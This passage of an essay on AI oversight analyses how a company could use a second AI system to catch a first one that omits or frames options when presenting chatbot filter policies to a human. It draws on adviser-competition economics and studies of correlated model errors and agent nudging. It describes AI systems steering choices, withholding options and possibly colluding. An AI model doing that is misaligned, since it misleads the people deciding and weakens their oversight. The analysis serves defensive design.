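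A second system may also contribute a missing metric. If one system counts first refusals and the other counts people who never get an answer, neither C nor D dominates the other, so both stay in the table. But more metrics make the frontier longer, and somebody has to shorten it for the chooser. If the company gives that job to either system, that system can omit options again. Setting a coverage limit in advance would avoid this.

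Merging the two systems' tables does not remove their framing. If the first system stars D and reports harm per million requests, while the second stars B and uses percentages, the combined table has two stars and a mixture of units. Both systems should submit only settings and results. Software that neither controls should then print them with the same units, row order and rule for reporting uncertainty every time. The fixed format will still have some influence on the choice, but neither system can adapt it to favour a policy. A system could still move the middle of the table by submitting many strict policies, so the company should also limit how many rows each may add.

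### When competing advisers reveal the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between self-interested advisers brings out the truth when the decision-maker can verify the information they provide. If she is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the advisers' preferences, she may not need competition, because she can draw the right conclusion from what a single adviser leaves out. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it works better when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

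The chatbot example shows why opposition helps. Suppose the first system favours strict filters, the second favours lenient ones, and the company tests every option they add. If the table shows A, D and E, the chooser picks D, and the second system can get a more lenient result by adding C. If the table shows A, B and E, she picks B, and the first system can get a stricter result by adding C. Because she likes C best, one of the systems gains by adding it to any table that lacks it. This works even if she suspects neither system.

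If both systems favour strict filters, neither has a reason to add C to a table that lists only A, D and E, so she gets the same incomplete table from two sources.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, studied advice that the decision-maker cannot check, which economists call cheap talk. He proved that with several dimensions of uncertainty and more than one adviser, it is generically possible for the decision-maker to learn everything the advisers know, however large their conflicts of interest with her. Roughly, she relies on each adviser only where it has no reason to mislead her. Suppose one adviser wants a stricter filter than she does but shares her view on the length of replies, and another wants longer replies but shares her view on strictness. She can ask the first about length and the second about strictness.

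The working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives a sufficient condition for advisers who report simultaneously and have quadratic preferences, which is that their ideal points are linearly independent. Two advisers who lean the same way don't meet this condition, and neither do two who lean in exactly opposite directions, although opposition helps when the chooser can verify their reports.

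The company would struggle to apply this result because it seldom knows how its systems are biased, and some combinations of outcomes are impossible. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) examined when full revelation is possible with more general sets of states. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) also covers limits on the feasible policies and uncertainty about the direction and size of each adviser's bias. For a chatbot filter, testing the systems' claims is simpler than working out which system to believe on each question.

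Competition can even reduce the information people get. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two firms that each sell a drug with a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50 percent. Each firm can publish full test results for its own drug or publish nothing.

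| What the firms publish | First firm's share of patients (percent) | Second firm's share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 25 | 25 |
| Only the first publishes | 20 | 40 |
| Both publish | 34 | 34 |

Both firms would do better if both published, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does. As a result, patients learn nothing. If each firm could also test its rival's drug, it would gain by publishing those results, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

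Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition between advisers is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion, whatever the advisers' preferences, if and only if each adviser alone can supply any additional information that all of them could supply together. This is because if collusion would reveal more, at least one adviser would prefer that result and could produce it alone. To meet this condition, the chatbot company would give both systems access to the same tests and let each test the other's policies. If each could report only on its own policies, the two might behave like the drug firms.

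The guarantee only compares competition with collusion, though. If two systems would agree to hide lenient policies, they could also hide those policies while competing without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also assumes that information takes no resources to provide, that the advisers report at the same time, and that neither can obscure the other's information with useless messages. When advisers take turns, each may withhold information to avoid prompting the other to reveal more. The company can at least require both systems to submit their lists before either sees the other's.

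When gathering information takes effort, it may help to create opposition deliberately. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which an employer can't observe agents' effort. In that model, hiring two advocates with opposed interests was better than hiring one unbiased agent. The company could likewise tell one system to find the best lenient policies and the other to find the best strict ones. Such instructions may work, as the assigned personas did in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, but they might not fully cancel a bias that both systems acquired in training.

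### How different are two language models?

Nobody appears to have measured whether leading models lean the same way when they select options from a frontier. The closest evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, such pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

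Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and the models were right to rank them low, but the result suggests that when one model drops an option, others are likely to drop it too.

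*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes.

More recent models show no sign of diverging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

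effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent information as 1.4 judges, and two would provide about as much as 1.3.

Buying the second system from another company doesn't reliably help. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three models from Google. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs of models with different origins agreed on 43.9 percent of their errors and pairs with the same origin on 42.0 percent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), however, found slightly higher correlations within model families than between them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found, for models from six laboratories, that the size of such correlations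 can depend on how researchers score the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Whether a second system would expose the steering depends on how differently the two systems err. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to improve on than an auditor from the same family did. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the auditor whose errors overlapped least with that model's, and by 3 with the one whose errors overlapped most. These results come from only six combinations of models.

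Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The small models are less accurate, but they may still be useful for finding missing options. If two systems miss a good option with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

chance that both miss it = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

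The table below uses correlations from Hossain and colleagues and assumes that the first system misses 20 percent of good options. Their models judged answers rather than searching for policies, so the table is only illustrative.

| Second system | Good options it misses (percent) | Correlation with the first | Share of the first system's omissions it restores (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 20 | 0 | 80 |
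| Equally good but similar | 20 | 0.56 | 35 |
| Weaker but different | 40 | 0.07 | 53 |

The weaker system restores more of the missing options than the similar system does, even though it misses twice as many options overall. Its bad suggestions do little harm because the company tests every proposal and drops the dominated ones.

Voting makes worse use of this diversity. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not reliably identify which one. A company that can test its options can identify the good ones without a vote, so it should test any policy that either system proposes, not only those that both propose.

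Adding more systems can't recover an option that all of them miss. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent. That was about 2.5 times the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models, although it rests on only 17 problems. The company could measure how often its own two systems share a blind spot by giving both of them problems with known frontiers and counting the options that neither finds.

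Correlated errors are more dangerous when the company has to estimate results it can't measure. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models estimating quantities tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The average correlation between their errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less affected by extreme cases. Two systems that give similar estimates of a policy's refusal rate may therefore both be far from the truth.

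Suppose both systems show policies A, D and E. Before seeing either table, the chooser thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a good policy exists between A and D. She also thinks each system would miss such a policy 20 percent of the time. After seeing one table without it, she should lower the chance that it exists to about 17 percent. If the systems were independent, the second table would lower it to about 4 percent. But if the second system omits whatever the first omits, the chance should stay at about 17 percent. She sees the same two tables in both cases, so she could mistake a shared bias for independent confirmation.

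Two systems' leans may be more or less similar than their errors, and unlike an error, a lean can't be found by checking an answer key. The company can compare the leans by running the label-swap test on both systems. If both favour strict filters, it should look for a different system to pair with the first.

### Why the second system should start from the raw problem

Showing the second system the first one's table and asking whether it is fair would be quicker, but the second system may rate the table too favorably if the two systems are similar. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71 percent correct and a model from another family as 67 percent correct, although the model from the other family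 was 10 percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

The table could also steer the reviewer the way it steers people. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents that ignored the promotion would pick the promoted product half the time.

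| How the shop promoted a product | Chosen without reasoning (percent) | Chosen with high reasoning (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected it | 92 | 86 |
| Said it had the highest customer satisfaction | 96 | 98 |

Letting the agents reason at length made them slightly less likely to accept the default but slightly more likely to follow other customers. Customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose a product, so the second result is not clearly a flaw. The agents also had little other information, whereas a system reviewing the chatbot policies would have test results. But a second system that reads "the first system recommends D" may treat this as evidence even if the first system picked D out of habit, and more reasoning may not prevent this.

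The models also varied in how often they kept the default. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept it 48 percent of the time with high reasoning, about as often as chance, and 84 percent of the time without reasoning.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the default itself. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models in a game where each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. Filling in a number as the default raised the probability that a model would choose it by an average of 42 to 70 percentage points, depending on how one sentence presented the default. In a second game, about contributing to a common fund, the increase was 15 to 43 points.

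One of the filled-in numbers was 26, which matches none of the game's strategic benchmarks. GPT-5.4 gave it a probability of 27 percent when told that the number was preselected and could be changed, and 88 percent when told that it was pre-filled and could be kept or replaced. Montero-Porras and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini, and they turned off reasoning in the GPT models. The defaults had less influence when a model had three numbers to choose from instead of 31, so they might also have less influence on a choice among five policies.

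The first system's report might influence the second in ways that a human reader wouldn't notice. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings contained more information that a language model could use to predict whether an AI agent would select the product. The increase was more than 40 percent of the maximum possible. A study with human participants found little or no change in how much information people could use. The data are observational, and sellers may have copied successful listings, but similar cues could appear in an AI's report without anyone intending them.

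The second system should therefore receive the original problem and access to the tests, but not the first system's table, commentary or recommendation. The company should also check the problem statement, since a role description in it could push both systems the same way.

### What a second search costs

None of these studies compares the cost of a second system with the value of the steering it would prevent. Running the models may be cheap. Chen's reported experiments, which covered up to 67 models, cost about $270 in total, although they used short questions rather than long searches.

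Testing the policies can take more work. Suppose the first system tries 50 policies and tests each on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 harmful requests, for 500,000 requests in total. A complete second search would double that. If both systems send their proposals to one shared testing tool, the company has to test each policy only once. If 10 of the second system's proposals were new, they would add 100,000 requests. But a fault in the shared tool would affect both systems' numbers, so the company should retest a few policies another way.

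Shared tests also save people time by settling most disagreements about facts. People would still have to decide which metrics to include and whether a policy is legal or practical. These decisions may take longer than the tests, but the company wanted humans to make them, and without a second system they might not have known there was anything to decide.

The company could instead ask the second system only for missing options, such as five policies that might belong on the frontier. Testing them would take 50,000 requests if all five were new. The second system should propose them before it sees the first system's list, since otherwise it may offer only small variations on the policies already listed. This catches omissions with a tenth of the test requests needed for a full search, but it won't reveal a missing metric unless the company asks for metrics too.

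The second system could be a simple script instead of a language model. For a filter with a single dial, the script could test 16 evenly spaced settings with 160,000 requests, and it would not share any lean that language models acquire in training. This becomes impractical as the number of dials grows. With six dials and ten settings on each, the script would have to test a million policies, so the company would again need an AI to choose which ones to test.
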